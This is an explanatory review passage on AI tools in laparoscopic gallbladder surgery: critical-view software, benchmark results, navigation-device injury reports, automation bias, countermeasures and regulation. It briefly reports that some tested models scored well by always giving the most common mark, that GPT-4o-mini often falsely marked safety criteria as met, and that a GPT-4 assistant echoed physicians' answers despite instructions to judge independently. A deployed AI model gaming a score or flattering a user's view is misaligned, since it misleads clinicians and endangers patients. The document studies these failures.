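Before clipping and cutting the cystic duct, the surgeon is supposed to reach the critical view of safety, which guards against mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct. It has three criteria. The surgeon must clear the fat and scar tissue from the triangle between the gallbladder, the liver and the ducts, separate the lowest part of the gallbladder from the liver, and see exactly two tubes entering the gallbladder, the cystic duct and the artery beside it.

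Software can assess the same criteria from the video and show the surgeon which ones the dissection has met. It performed well in two small studies. In a prospective series of 40 operations, an AI system's assessment matched that of blinded experts every time. Leifman and colleagues built their software into the live video equipment, and the systematic review reports 97% sensitivity and 100% specificity over 40 operations. O'Keeffe (2026), in *The digital scalpel*, adds that the software withheld confirmation in every case where inflammation or distorted anatomy kept the surgeon from reaching the view. This is the most important part of the result because a false confirmation would encourage an uneasy surgeon to cut.

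But 40 operations is a small sample. A system that disagreed with the experts in 5% of cases would still have about a one in eight chance of matching them in all 40. Nearly all the evidence also comes from planned operations at single hospitals on gallbladders with little inflammation. As O'Keeffe points out, a good surgeon needs help least in these cases, while badly inflamed gallbladders cause most of the injuries. The American surgical society SAGES has run a challenge across 54 institutions in 24 countries to find out whether such models work on other hospitals' videos. No regulator has cleared a system to decide by itself that it is safe to cut.

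The software may help most by getting surgeons to do the check at all. Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026), in *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation*, note that surgeons still seldom achieve the critical view, although it is widely endorsed, and that their written reports of it are inaccurate. The systematic review also describes a study by Wu and colleagues of an AI coach that gave surgeons feedback on their performance. Surgeons with the coach improved significantly more at reaching the view than surgeons who taught themselves, and the review gives the change as 11% to 78%. Unlike an overlay, a coach of this kind can't distract anyone during an operation.

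Researchers have begun testing live AI guidance on patients. *Early-stage clinical evaluation of real-time artificial intelligence assistance for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) reports on one system in the kind of small study that normally comes before a trial. A randomised trial of 70 patients, listed in BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, gives surgeons two AI models at once, including one that colours safe and unsafe zones. According to the registry details on Syfrah (2025), the main outcome is whether blinded experts who watch the recording agree that the surgeon reached the full critical view. The trial was due to finish in July 2026, but its results do not appear to have been published.

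Even a good result would leave open whether the guidance prevents injuries. If one operation in 1,000 injures a bile duct, a trial would need roughly 47,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a halving of that rate. The critical view is a reasonable stand-in for injuries, but a tool can raise the score without preventing them, just as a tool can raise the adenoma detection rate without preventing colorectal cancer.

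### General AI models watching surgery

AI tools for zone marking and the critical view mostly use models built for one task. A general model, like those behind chatbots, would be more flexible because it could name the anatomy, describe the operation and answer the surgeon's questions. But in 2026 tests, these models were still poor at much simpler tasks.

*A Comparative Study in Surgical AI* (Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the instruments visible in surgical video. The study was a collaboration between the University of Chicago's Booth business school and surgeons. One test used 19,923 frames of gallbladder video with six possible instruments, and an answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the instruments in the frame.

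| Model | Frames fully correct |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, after training on surgical video | 83.0% |
| YOLOv12-m, a small detector trained for the task | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.4% |
| Answering "grasper and hook" every time | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3, untrained | 6.9% |

The general models had no training for this task, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of the approach's limits. However, the gallbladder videos are public, and some of the models may have been trained on them, which could have raised their scores.

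Skobelev and colleagues also used a much harder set of private videos, covering 66 operations at the base of the skull and 31 possible instruments. The small detector got 54.7% of frames fully right, while people with no clinical background learned to label the instruments almost perfectly after a little training. A general model that the researchers trained heavily was right on 98.6% of frames from the operations in its training set but on less than 40% of frames from new operations. Rare instruments were especially difficult. One appeared in only 94 training frames, and a trained model missed it in all 497 test frames that contained it.

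In gallbladder surgery, the most worrying failure is an error that the software and the surgeon share. Software trained mostly on ordinary gallbladders is likely to misread unusual ones, as the surgeons studied by Way and colleagues did. A surgeon who made the same error would then see an overlay that matched their own reading and take it as confirmation.

Judging an operation is harder for AI than naming instruments. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, tested 17 general and medical models on recorded video of seven kinds of surgery. The best model named the right step 24.8% of the time, worse than the 29.9% it would have scored by always guessing the most common step. The best model's agreement with experts on the critical view of safety, a check surgeons make during gallbladder removal, was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

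Some models scored 71.2% on the critical view by giving every operation the most common mark, so they did not distinguish safe views from unsafe ones. A hospital that saw only the score might think them fairly good. Other models, such as GPT-4o-mini, made a more dangerous mistake, often marking criteria as met when the experts had scored them low. GPT-4o-mini was right 15.6% of the time, against 32.8% for random answers. Zhang and colleagues then let models search surgical textbooks, guidelines and tutorial videos and use tools for locating objects. This helped mainly with recognising what was in view, and much less with expert judgments. They tested mostly small or older models, so newer ones may do better.

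AI models may answer some questions about surgical images correctly by using clues in the wording rather than the image. When *SurgCheck* (2026) removed such clues, one model's accuracy fell from 28.1% to 24.6%.

Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* concludes that the intuition-guided touch of an experienced surgeon still vastly outperforms AI. That may well be true, but the study compared models with trained labellers at spotting instruments and did not test surgeons' intuition. Neeraj Mainkar of the Surgical Data Science Collective, which supplied the private videos, makes a better argument in the same article. He says the hard part of surgery is deciding what matters for a particular patient at a particular moment, which neither benchmark measures.

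### Highlighting and navigation

Software can also colour a ureter, a nerve or a blood vessel that the surgeon wants to avoid. As with the zones, the model marks the part of each video frame that looks like the structure. There is little evidence from surgeons who use such highlighting. The main example so far is the experiment with colorectal videos, in which only the less qualified surgeons benefited. For bile ducts, O'Keeffe thinks the best-validated aid in a hospital without advanced equipment is a dye that glows under near-infrared light. The dye shows where the bile actually flows, so it is more likely to reveal a misreading than an overlay, which only interprets the picture that the surgeon is already looking at.

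Navigation systems track an instrument and show its tip as a marker on a scan taken before the operation, so a surgeon working inside the nose can see how close it is to the brain or a major artery. In the TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use in sinus operations, machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. If the marker drifts, the picture still looks normal, and the surgeon may find out only by touching a known landmark and seeing the marker in the wrong place.

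### What injury reports can show

Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to TruDi in 2021. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, before that change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026). Since the change, it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved the system showing an instrument in the wrong place. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain through the nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain.

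Both stroke patients have sued. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery." If so, this could be a severe case of masking, in which the surgeon felt safe because the marker on the screen showed his instrument in the wrong place. But surgeons can also injure arteries without navigation and without sensing danger first, so the account doesn't show that the marker caused the injury. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury.

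The rise in reports looks damning, from fewer than three a year to about 25. But the number depends on three things:

*reports per year = operations per year × problems per operation × share of problems reported*

If surgeons used the system three times as often after 2021, and hospitals and lawyers were three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold with no change in safety. Nobody publishes the number of operations or the share of problems reported, so the rate of problems per operation can't be calculated from the reports. The reports can also undercount problems, because clinicians may never report many of them. The FDA warns that its reports often lack detail and that several may describe the same incident.

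The reports also cannot establish a cause, because they record only that a device was in use when something went wrong. To blame the AI, investigators would need to know whether the marker was wrong, whether the new software made it wrong, and whether the surgeon would have done better without it.

TruDi's recalls show why that is hard. In September 2023, Acclarent told customers to stop using one scraping instrument with the system until they updated the software, because the screen could show the instrument's tip in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a software design change and lists 141 units, without mentioning AI. RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) describes a later recall of 1,198 adapters, because certain versions of the hardware might not be accurate enough when used together. A marker can therefore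 be wrong for reasons unrelated to machine learning, and the danger to a surgeon who trusts it is the same.

Recalls are firmer evidence than injury reports because the company has accepted that there is a fault. Reuters cites a study that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. That is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The FDA doesn't require tests on patients for most AI devices, since manufacturers can point to an earlier device without AI. The simplest remedy would be a register of every operation that uses such a system. It would provide the total number of operations, which is currently missing, and let researchers compare injuries with the AI features on and off.

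### What surgeons want from it

For *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons on five continents, showing them video of robotic operations on the upper digestive tract. Of the surgeons, 79.2% had never used AI during an operation, and 83.0% rated their own knowledge of it as average or lower. Still, 86.8% thought it could improve surgical performance.

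The surgeons gave anatomy recognition the highest average score for usefulness (4.57), followed by risk detection (4.45) and a model that can discuss the video (3.94). Guidance on decisions (3.51) and software that recognises which step they are on (3.36) came last. So they would rather have help with seeing than advice on what to do. But an overlay that helps them see can also hide a cue, and a surgeon may not notice that colouring a duct is itself a kind of advice.

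About three-quarters of the survey's respondents were confident in relying on AI tools that had passed clinical validation. That confidence is reasonable if the validation is good, but the surgeons in the experiment STITCHES described accepted most of the wrong overlays they saw. The survey is also small, and most respondents had never worked with the tools they were judging.

### What the camera never records

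Results from mammography may not carry over to surgery. A radiologist can go back to an image, and a hospital can send the riskiest images to a second reader, as the Swedish screening service did. A surgeon makes small decisions every few seconds, has no time to weigh each coloured patch, and can't undo a cut.

Not every moment of an operation is rushed. Clipping and cutting the cystic duct is irreversible, but the surgeon can usually take another minute before doing it. The surgeon can also check a doubt by pulling on the tissue, looking at it from behind or injecting dye, whereas a radiologist who doubts a mammogram has to order another test. A hunch is therefore more useful to a surgeon, who can act on it and get new evidence almost at once.

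Besides lacking touch, an AI that works from the video misses what the rest of the team is doing. *Evolving surgical teams* describes how teams come to rely on unspoken cues and how each scrub nurse learns to anticipate particular surgeons. A nurse's hesitation before handing over the clips may mean something to the surgeon, but the camera inside the abdomen doesn't capture it. The article notes that data collected during surgery are scarce and consist mainly of such camera views, although researchers have experimented with sound, robot movements and physiological signals.

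AI could strengthen or weaken these cues. According to the article, surgeons who see themselves as the only decision-maker can cause catastrophes by ignoring colleagues' concerns. A junior assistant may find it easier to speak up by pointing at a red zone on a screen that everyone can see. But if the zone is green, an assistant with concerns would have to contradict both the surgeon and the software.

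Robots that operate by themselves would make all this harder. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* reports that a robot from Johns Hopkins University, trained on surgical videos, completed a 17-step phase of gallbladder removal in all eight trials, on animal tissue outside the body. A robot that failed 10% of the time would still have about a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. The Johns Hopkins robot also accepts spoken corrections, such as being told to move its left arm slightly, according to Observador's *Estudo. Robô realiza a primeira cirurgia realista sem ajuda humana* (2025). Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, thinks robotic surgery has already reached "high autonomy", in which a robot makes decisions while a person supervises, but the evidence for gallbladder removal is still from the laboratory. The supervisor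 would have to recognise a coming mistake from the screen, without a hand on the tissue, and in time to stop the robot. If robots did most of the operations, supervisors would also get little of the practice that teaches surgeons to recognise mistakes that early.

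## Designing surgical tools that keep the surgeon judging

Whether an overlay hides a surgeon's doubts depends partly on design choices, such as when it appears, what it shows when the software is unsure, and whether the surgeon has to commit to a view first. Researchers have tested several of these choices, but mostly with radiologists, volunteers or written cases, and hardly ever during operations.

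### Showing less on the screen

The simplest way to keep surgeons from missing cues is to leave the overlay off for most of the operation, so that it doesn't cover tissue or draw their eyes away from the edge of the picture. Surgeons could turn it on with a foot pedal, or the software could show it only at critical steps.

The largest test of a sparing display comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, most examinations never had marks, and radiologists still found more cancers. The sparing display may have helped, but no group in the trial saw marks on every examination, so the size of its effect is unknown. In surgery, the experiments with hidden screws and swabs compared constant guidance with no guidance or with a second monitor. Nobody appears to have compared a constant overlay with one that surgeons call up.

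An overlay that appears only on request helps only surgeons who already have a doubt. Most of the surgeons in Way and colleagues' cases never suspected an injury, and a surgeon who suspects nothing has no reason to press the pedal. To help these surgeons, the software has to appear unasked at least once before they cut a duct.

Surgeons also need to know what the software can't detect. A blank area is evidence of safety only if the software checked the tissue and found nothing. The area may also be blank because blood or smoke hid the tissue, or because the software doesn't check for the kind of problem present.

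Grey hatching would show surgeons which areas the software could not read. The nearest evidence is the 2023 experiment *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection*, but it tested a general warning about the software's drawbacks, whereas surgeons would need a warning tied to a place on the screen. Hatching adds clutter, so it should appear only while the overlay is on.

### Who should answer first

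A clinician who records an opinion before seeing the AI's has to form one first, and the record makes any later change of mind visible. However, a randomised trial suggests that whether the clinician should go first depends on the task.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own assessment with theirs. Twenty-seven physicians used it from the start, and 43 only after answering alone. Scores averaged 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with the usual sources. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

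The 75% comes from the 43 physicians' own answers before they saw the AI, so part of their later gain may be due to taking a second look. Still, plain GPT-4 had barely helped physicians on the same cases in Goh and colleagues' trial. The new design probably helped, although these physicians also had more experience with AI.

Consulting the AI second probably lowered the physicians' scores, because the AI alone scored 87% to 90%, compared with 75% for the physicians on their own. The more it influenced them, the better they did. The same influence would do harm on a task where the AI is weaker than the clinician. The trial also included no planted errors, and a written case contains little that could prompt a hunch.

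Letting the physician go first had another drawback. Physicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and its answers then leaned towards theirs, although it was instructed to assess the case independently first. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen any physician's answer. A second opinion that copies the first adds nothing, so the software should finalize its assessment before it receives the clinician's.

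But some physicians answered before they saw the AI's answer, so their scores show how it changed their judgment. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The large screening trials did not count losses like those 12. When the AI goes first, there is no earlier answer to compare, so nobody can tell which right answers it displaced.

During an operation, having the surgeon name a duct before the software does seems the better default, since the surgeon, unlike the software, can move the tissue. Going first takes a few seconds, but it can make people hold on to their own mistakes, as some of Kunar's volunteers did when the software had marked a cancer correctly.

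### Making people think before they accept

Recording an answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they see or accept the machine's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

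*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in one-off decisions. But three versions failed, especially among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking, in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. The steps that reduced over-reliance most were also often the ones users found most frustrating or cumbersome, which gives a busy hospital a reason to switch them off.

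During surgery, a forcing step could make the surgeon miss a cue. A question that interrupts the dissection would add to the surgeon's mental workload, and in Hughes-Hallett's experiment a higher workload made people far less likely to notice the swab. The software should therefore ask questions only when the surgeon's hands are still.

*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) recommends forcing partly because it makes people rely less on "hunches and intuitions". This helps with tasks where intuition is poor, such as predicting complications weeks ahead, but a surgeon who has to give reasons for a doubt may drop it if they can't find any. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* reports that nurses have this trouble when they try to justify a worry that rests on subtle signs.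 A surgical tool should therefore ask surgeons for their reasons when they want to go ahead, but let them raise a doubt without explaining it.

*AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations can make people accept more recommendations, even wrong ones. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A heat map over a duct gives the surgeon nothing to check, but if the tool reports that the lower end of the gallbladder is still attached to the liver and marks the place with an arrow, the surgeon can pull the tissue aside and see.

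### When the software is unsure

Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain. Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads a medical AI laboratory at Harvard, worked on that experiment. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, his remedy is to let the AI read the cases it is confident about, leave the rest to clinicians, and show clinicians its output only when they are unsure themselves.

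Combining the physician's and the AI's readings in a structured way can work on X-rays. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested several ways of doing this for a severe form of lung failure. One, called physician-aided AI, was more accurate than the physician alone for eight of nine physicians, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. It did not significantly reduce any physician's ability to catch the disease.

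A surgeon can't hand over part of the dissection in this way, but the software can hide its doubtful output. Suppose 5% of overlays are wrong, and the software can pick out the least reliable fifth, of which 17% are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. Hiding that fifth removes about two-thirds of the wrong overlays, but it also removes about 17 correct ones for every 100 overlays the software produces.

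The surgeon's unease would still matter for the overlays that remain. If surgeons are six times as likely to feel uneasy when an overlay is wrong as when it is right, a high-confidence overlay that makes a surgeon uneasy has about an 11% chance of being wrong.

This method works only if the software can detect its own uncertainty, and a model trained on ordinary gallbladders may assign high confidence to a wrong answer about an unusual one. Surgeons could also read an empty screen as an all-clear, so the display should state that the software can't assess the view. Showing a percentage instead leaves the surgeon to weigh it. The closest evidence from surgery is the series of 40 operations in which software withheld confirmation when the surgeon had not reached the critical view. Nobody appears to have tested whether withholding output in this way improves surgeons' decisions.

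### Practice without the tool

Sessions with the AI switched off let clinicians keep practising the judgments it would otherwise make for them. The evidence that such sessions work is weak. The Polish endoscopists did almost half of their later colonoscopies without the software and still found fewer adenomas in those procedures than before, so practice alone may not prevent a lapse of attention.

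Switching the tool off could also harm patients, but probably not much. If an overlay halved a bile duct injury rate of one in 1,000, a surgeon who removed 100 gallbladders a year and turned it off for 20 of them would cause one extra injury per century. A thousand such surgeons would cause ten a year. Nobody has shown that any overlay prevents injuries, so switching it off may cause no extra harm.

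These sessions would teach more if the software ran unseen and surgeons reviewed their disagreements with it afterwards, because they would get feedback as well as practice. The AI coach that Wu and colleagues tested did something similar and helped surgeons reach the critical view more often. Their study is the best surgical evidence that AI can teach, though they didn't test whether such feedback protects surgeons who also operate with an overlay.

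Hospitals should also track unassisted results, but data on one surgeon accumulate slowly. Suppose a surgeon performs 20 unaided operations a year and reaches the critical view in 80% of them. Reliably detecting a fall to 60% would take about 80 operations before the fall and 80 after, or four years of each. A department could pool its surgeons' results, or test each surgeon on 80 short recordings in an afternoon.

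Recordings and simulators can also show a surgeon rare events. A surgeon who does 100 gallbladder removals a year would cause a bile duct injury about once a decade, while a simulator can present ten misleading ducts in an hour. It is unknown whether this practice offsets the effects of regular AI use.

Under staged access, trainees would have to reach a set standard alone before they get the overlay. The school trial of AI in maths supports some restriction, but the small Polish study of colonoscopy trainees is evidence against it. A sensible compromise is to let trainees see the software's answer only after they have given their own. They would get feedback and still practise making their own judgements, and a supervising surgeon could see the overlay throughout to protect the patient.

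### Using worry as an input

A team at Columbia University built a tool that uses clinicians' hunches as data. When nurses are worried about a patient, they check on the patient more often and write more comments, sometimes well before the vital signs change. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that colleagues rarely read these comments. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records have no good equivalent.

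The Columbia tool, the CONCERN Early Warning System, uses these charting patterns, such as how often and when nurses record assessments, to predict whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Everyone on the clinical team sees a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list, updated hourly. A nurse's worry can therefore reach the doctor even if the nurse can't explain it. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Sarah Rossetti, who led the work, says the tool makes nurses' "expert instincts visible to the entire care team".

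Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or not and analysed 60,893 hospital stays.

| | With CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | – |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 36% lower risk |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
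| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 25% higher risk |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 9% shorter |

NEJM Journal Watch estimates that one death was avoided for every 250 patients, and notes that warning systems based on vital signs and laboratory tests have had mixed results. Rossetti and colleagues think the extra transfers saved lives by getting patients to intensive care sooner.

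A third fewer deaths is a very large effect for a coloured icon, and the way the trial counted deaths may have inflated it. The trial counted a death only if the patient had not already had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer. Some patients transferred to intensive care because of the icon may therefore have died there without being counted. The adjusted figures imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers, so these uncounted deaths could explain the whole gap only if nearly all the extra transferred patients died, which is unlikely. The trial also excluded patients who had do-not-resuscitate orders before any such event. If a red icon led teams to discuss those orders sooner, more of the sickest patients would have been excluded from the CONCERN group.

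Even if the true benefit is half as large, this is the best evidence that a computer can strengthen an intuitive signal. But the benefit could wear off. If nurses began to check patients because the icon had turned yellow, the score would partly reflect its own earlier output, and if they waited for the icon before worrying, the tool would lose its input. One year at each site is too short to rule this out.

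A surgical tool might detect hesitation. The surgeons Moulton studied slowed down when something bothered them, and a robot's logs or the video would show the instruments stopping or the camera pulling back. Software could alert a senior colleague when a surgeon hesitates for unusually long near the bile duct. Nobody appears to have built and tested such a tool. Surgeons also pause for many harmless reasons, and some would object to software that reports their doubts.

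### A prompt to pause

Software could also help a surgeon who should be hesitating but isn't. It could measure how much the current view differs from those in its training videos and, when the difference is large, signal the surgeon to stop and look again. This would target the "drifting" that Moulton's surgeons described. The signal wouldn't name a structure or suggest a cut, so it couldn't direct the surgeon to the wrong duct.

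No published trial appears to have tested such a tool in surgery. Its main problem would be false alarms. Suppose the surgeon is about to cut the wrong duct in one of every 1,000 operations, and the prompt appears in 80% of those and 10% of the others. It would then give about 125 false alarms for each correct one. If each pause took 30 seconds, the false alarms would add about an hour of operating time for each dangerous moment caught. That delay would be worth it, but a surgeon who has seen 60 false prompts may ignore the next one.

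A prompt without an answer may also be less useful than it seems. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but worked less well than complete solutions. The physicians in the sepsis experiment seemed to think harder when they had a specific recommendation to disagree with. A good compromise would be to show a bare prompt first and give the software's reason when the surgeon asks for it.

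### A gallbladder tool, from first incision to clipping

The following design combines these ideas for keyhole removal of the gallbladder. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Stage | What appears | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first incision | Nothing | Tells the team where trouble is likely, given the scans and any past inflammation |
| Inserting the camera and exposing the gallbladder | Nothing | Operates as usual |
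| Clearing fat and scar tissue around the ducts | Nothing, unless the surgeon presses a pedal. Then thin outlines for ten seconds, with hatching over what the software can't read | Names the structure aloud before pressing |
| An unusual view at any point | A plain border around the screen, with no location | Stops, pulls the camera back, looks again, and asks for the reason if it would help |
| Two tubes in view, before any clip | The software's verdict on the critical view, fixed beforehand but hidden until the surgeon has answered | Names both tubes, judges each criterion, and asks whether anything bothers anyone in the room |
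| Any doubt, from a person or the software | The unmet criterion and its place on the screen, if the software has found one | Looks from behind, injects dye, takes an X-ray or calls a colleague |
| Clipping and cutting | Nothing | Clips only when the doubt is resolved |
| After the operation | A recording of each disagreement | Reviews it in a few minutes |

The most important rule is that the software can raise a doubt but never cancel one. If the surgeon or the nurse is uneasy, a green signal from the software doesn't allow the surgeon to clip.

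Suppose a surgeon is about to clip the wrong tube in ten of every 1,000 operations, feels uneasy in six of those ten, and uses software that misses three of the ten. If the surgeon clips whenever the software approves, the wrong tube is clipped in three operations. If doubt from either the surgeon or the software leads to a further check that settles the matter, and the two miss cases independently, that number falls to about one. If the software misses only cases that the surgeon also misses, the number stays at three even with the further check. A source of information that the software lacks, such as dye or touch, is therefore worth more than a better verdict from the same video.

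The rule requires extra checks. If surgeons are uneasy in 10% of ordinary operations and the software objects in 5%, about 14% would need a check. The checks also have to be reliable. Surgeons often misread routine X-rays of the ducts, so someone who has not yet committed to an answer should read them.

Naming the tubes first protects a surgeon's hunch only if the surgeon has one. A surgeon under the visual illusion that Way and colleagues described would confidently name the wrong tube and might then defend the choice. That surgeon has to rely on the software's hidden verdict and the question to the room. Over hundreds of operations, the question could become a ritual that everyone answers without looking.

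### What regulators require

US rules take automation bias into account mainly when deciding which software to regulate. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, corrected a 6 January version that had replaced the 2022 guidance. Critics had said the 2022 guidance imposed unnecessary conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. One is that it doesn't analyse medical images, so an overlay remains a regulated device, as would a pause prompt that worked from the video.

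Another criterion in the FDA guidance is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on it. The FDA counts both errors of commission and errors of omission as automation bias, and warns that the bias grows when people have to act urgently. It therefore does not accept that clinicians can properly review software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions. That reasoning fits surgery well, but it only keeps such software under regulation. The guidance sets no limit on how much automation bias a regulated device may cause, and no test to measure it.

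European law goes further on paper. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale.

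The rule applies to those devices from 2 August 2028. The original date was a year earlier, but a delay took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, models already on the market before the deadline can stay on sale until their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep buying an overlay launched in 2027 for years without its maker having to meet Article 14.

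The rule may never apply to surgical tools in its present form, because the Commission has proposed making the device regulations the main framework. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that medical devices would then fall outside the high-risk rules unless a later act applied specific ones to them.

Awareness is also a weak protection. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had been trained in AI. The power to override doesn't help a surgeon who sees no reason to use it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and both matter a great deal in an operating room. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance testing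 can't easily assess whether human oversight is effective.

### A test with planted errors before approval

Regulators could require makers to measure how surgeons perform when the tool is wrong. The test would use recorded operations or, better, a simulator in which surgeons can pull on the tissue. Surgeons from hospitals that did not help develop the tool would work through the cases, with the tool randomly switched on or off for each. A few cases would contain errors: a mislabeled structure, a danger the software fails to mark, or an oddity it isn't designed to detect, like the screw in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. The errors should be ones the software has actually made, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

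The main result would be how often surgeons using the tool catch the problem, compared with surgeons working without it. A regulator might decide beforehand that the tool fails if it lowers that rate by ten percentage points or more. If unaided surgeons catch 70% of the problems, ruling out a fall that large would take about 330 judgments in each group. With four planted errors per surgeon, each group would need about 83 surgeons, and somewhat more because one surgeon's judgments are similar to each other. The experiment in STITCHES had 19 surgeons.

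The test should also measure the gain when the tool is right, and weigh it against the harm when the tool is wrong, based on how often the tool errs in practice. A tool that helps in 98% of cases may deserve approval even if it does some harm in the rest, as long as that harm doesn't include severed ducts. The same test could compare a plain overlay with one that has safeguards, to show whether the safeguards are worth the nuisance.

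Surgeons who meet four errors in 40 cases will probably be more alert than regular users, and a larger sample would not fix this weakness in the test. Makers should therefore repeat the test with regular users a year after launch and after each major update. That would be expensive, but far cheaper than a trial large enough to count injuries.

### How strong the evidence is

Most of these countermeasures have some support, but only AI feedback after an operation has shown a measured gain among surgeons.

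| How the signal is lost | Countermeasure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed cue | Overlay only on request or at critical steps | Indirect: used in a large breast-screening trial, but never compared with a constant display |
| Unnoticed cue | Marking what the software can't see | Weak: laboratory results for general warnings only |
| Unnoticed cue | Prompt to pause | None in surgery |
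| Overruled hunch | Recording one's own view first | Mixed: protects some right answers, but costs accuracy where the AI is better |
| Overruled hunch | Other cognitive forcing | Moderate outside surgery, with some failures |
| Overruled hunch | Explanations | Mixed: help when they are quick to check, and can mislead otherwise |
| Overruled hunch | Hiding or flagging uncertain output | Weak to moderate in radiology; feasible in 40 operations |
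| Overruled or unspoken hunch | Turning clinicians' worry into a score | Strong on hospital wards, with doubts about the size of the effect; none in surgery |
| Lost skill | Sessions without AI | Weak: one study suggests they may not be enough |
| Lost skill | AI feedback after the operation | Moderate: one small study in surgery, which did not test skill loss |
| Lost skill | Simulation and tracking of unassisted results | None for skill lost to AI |
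| Skill never learned | Staged access for trainees | Weak and conflicting |
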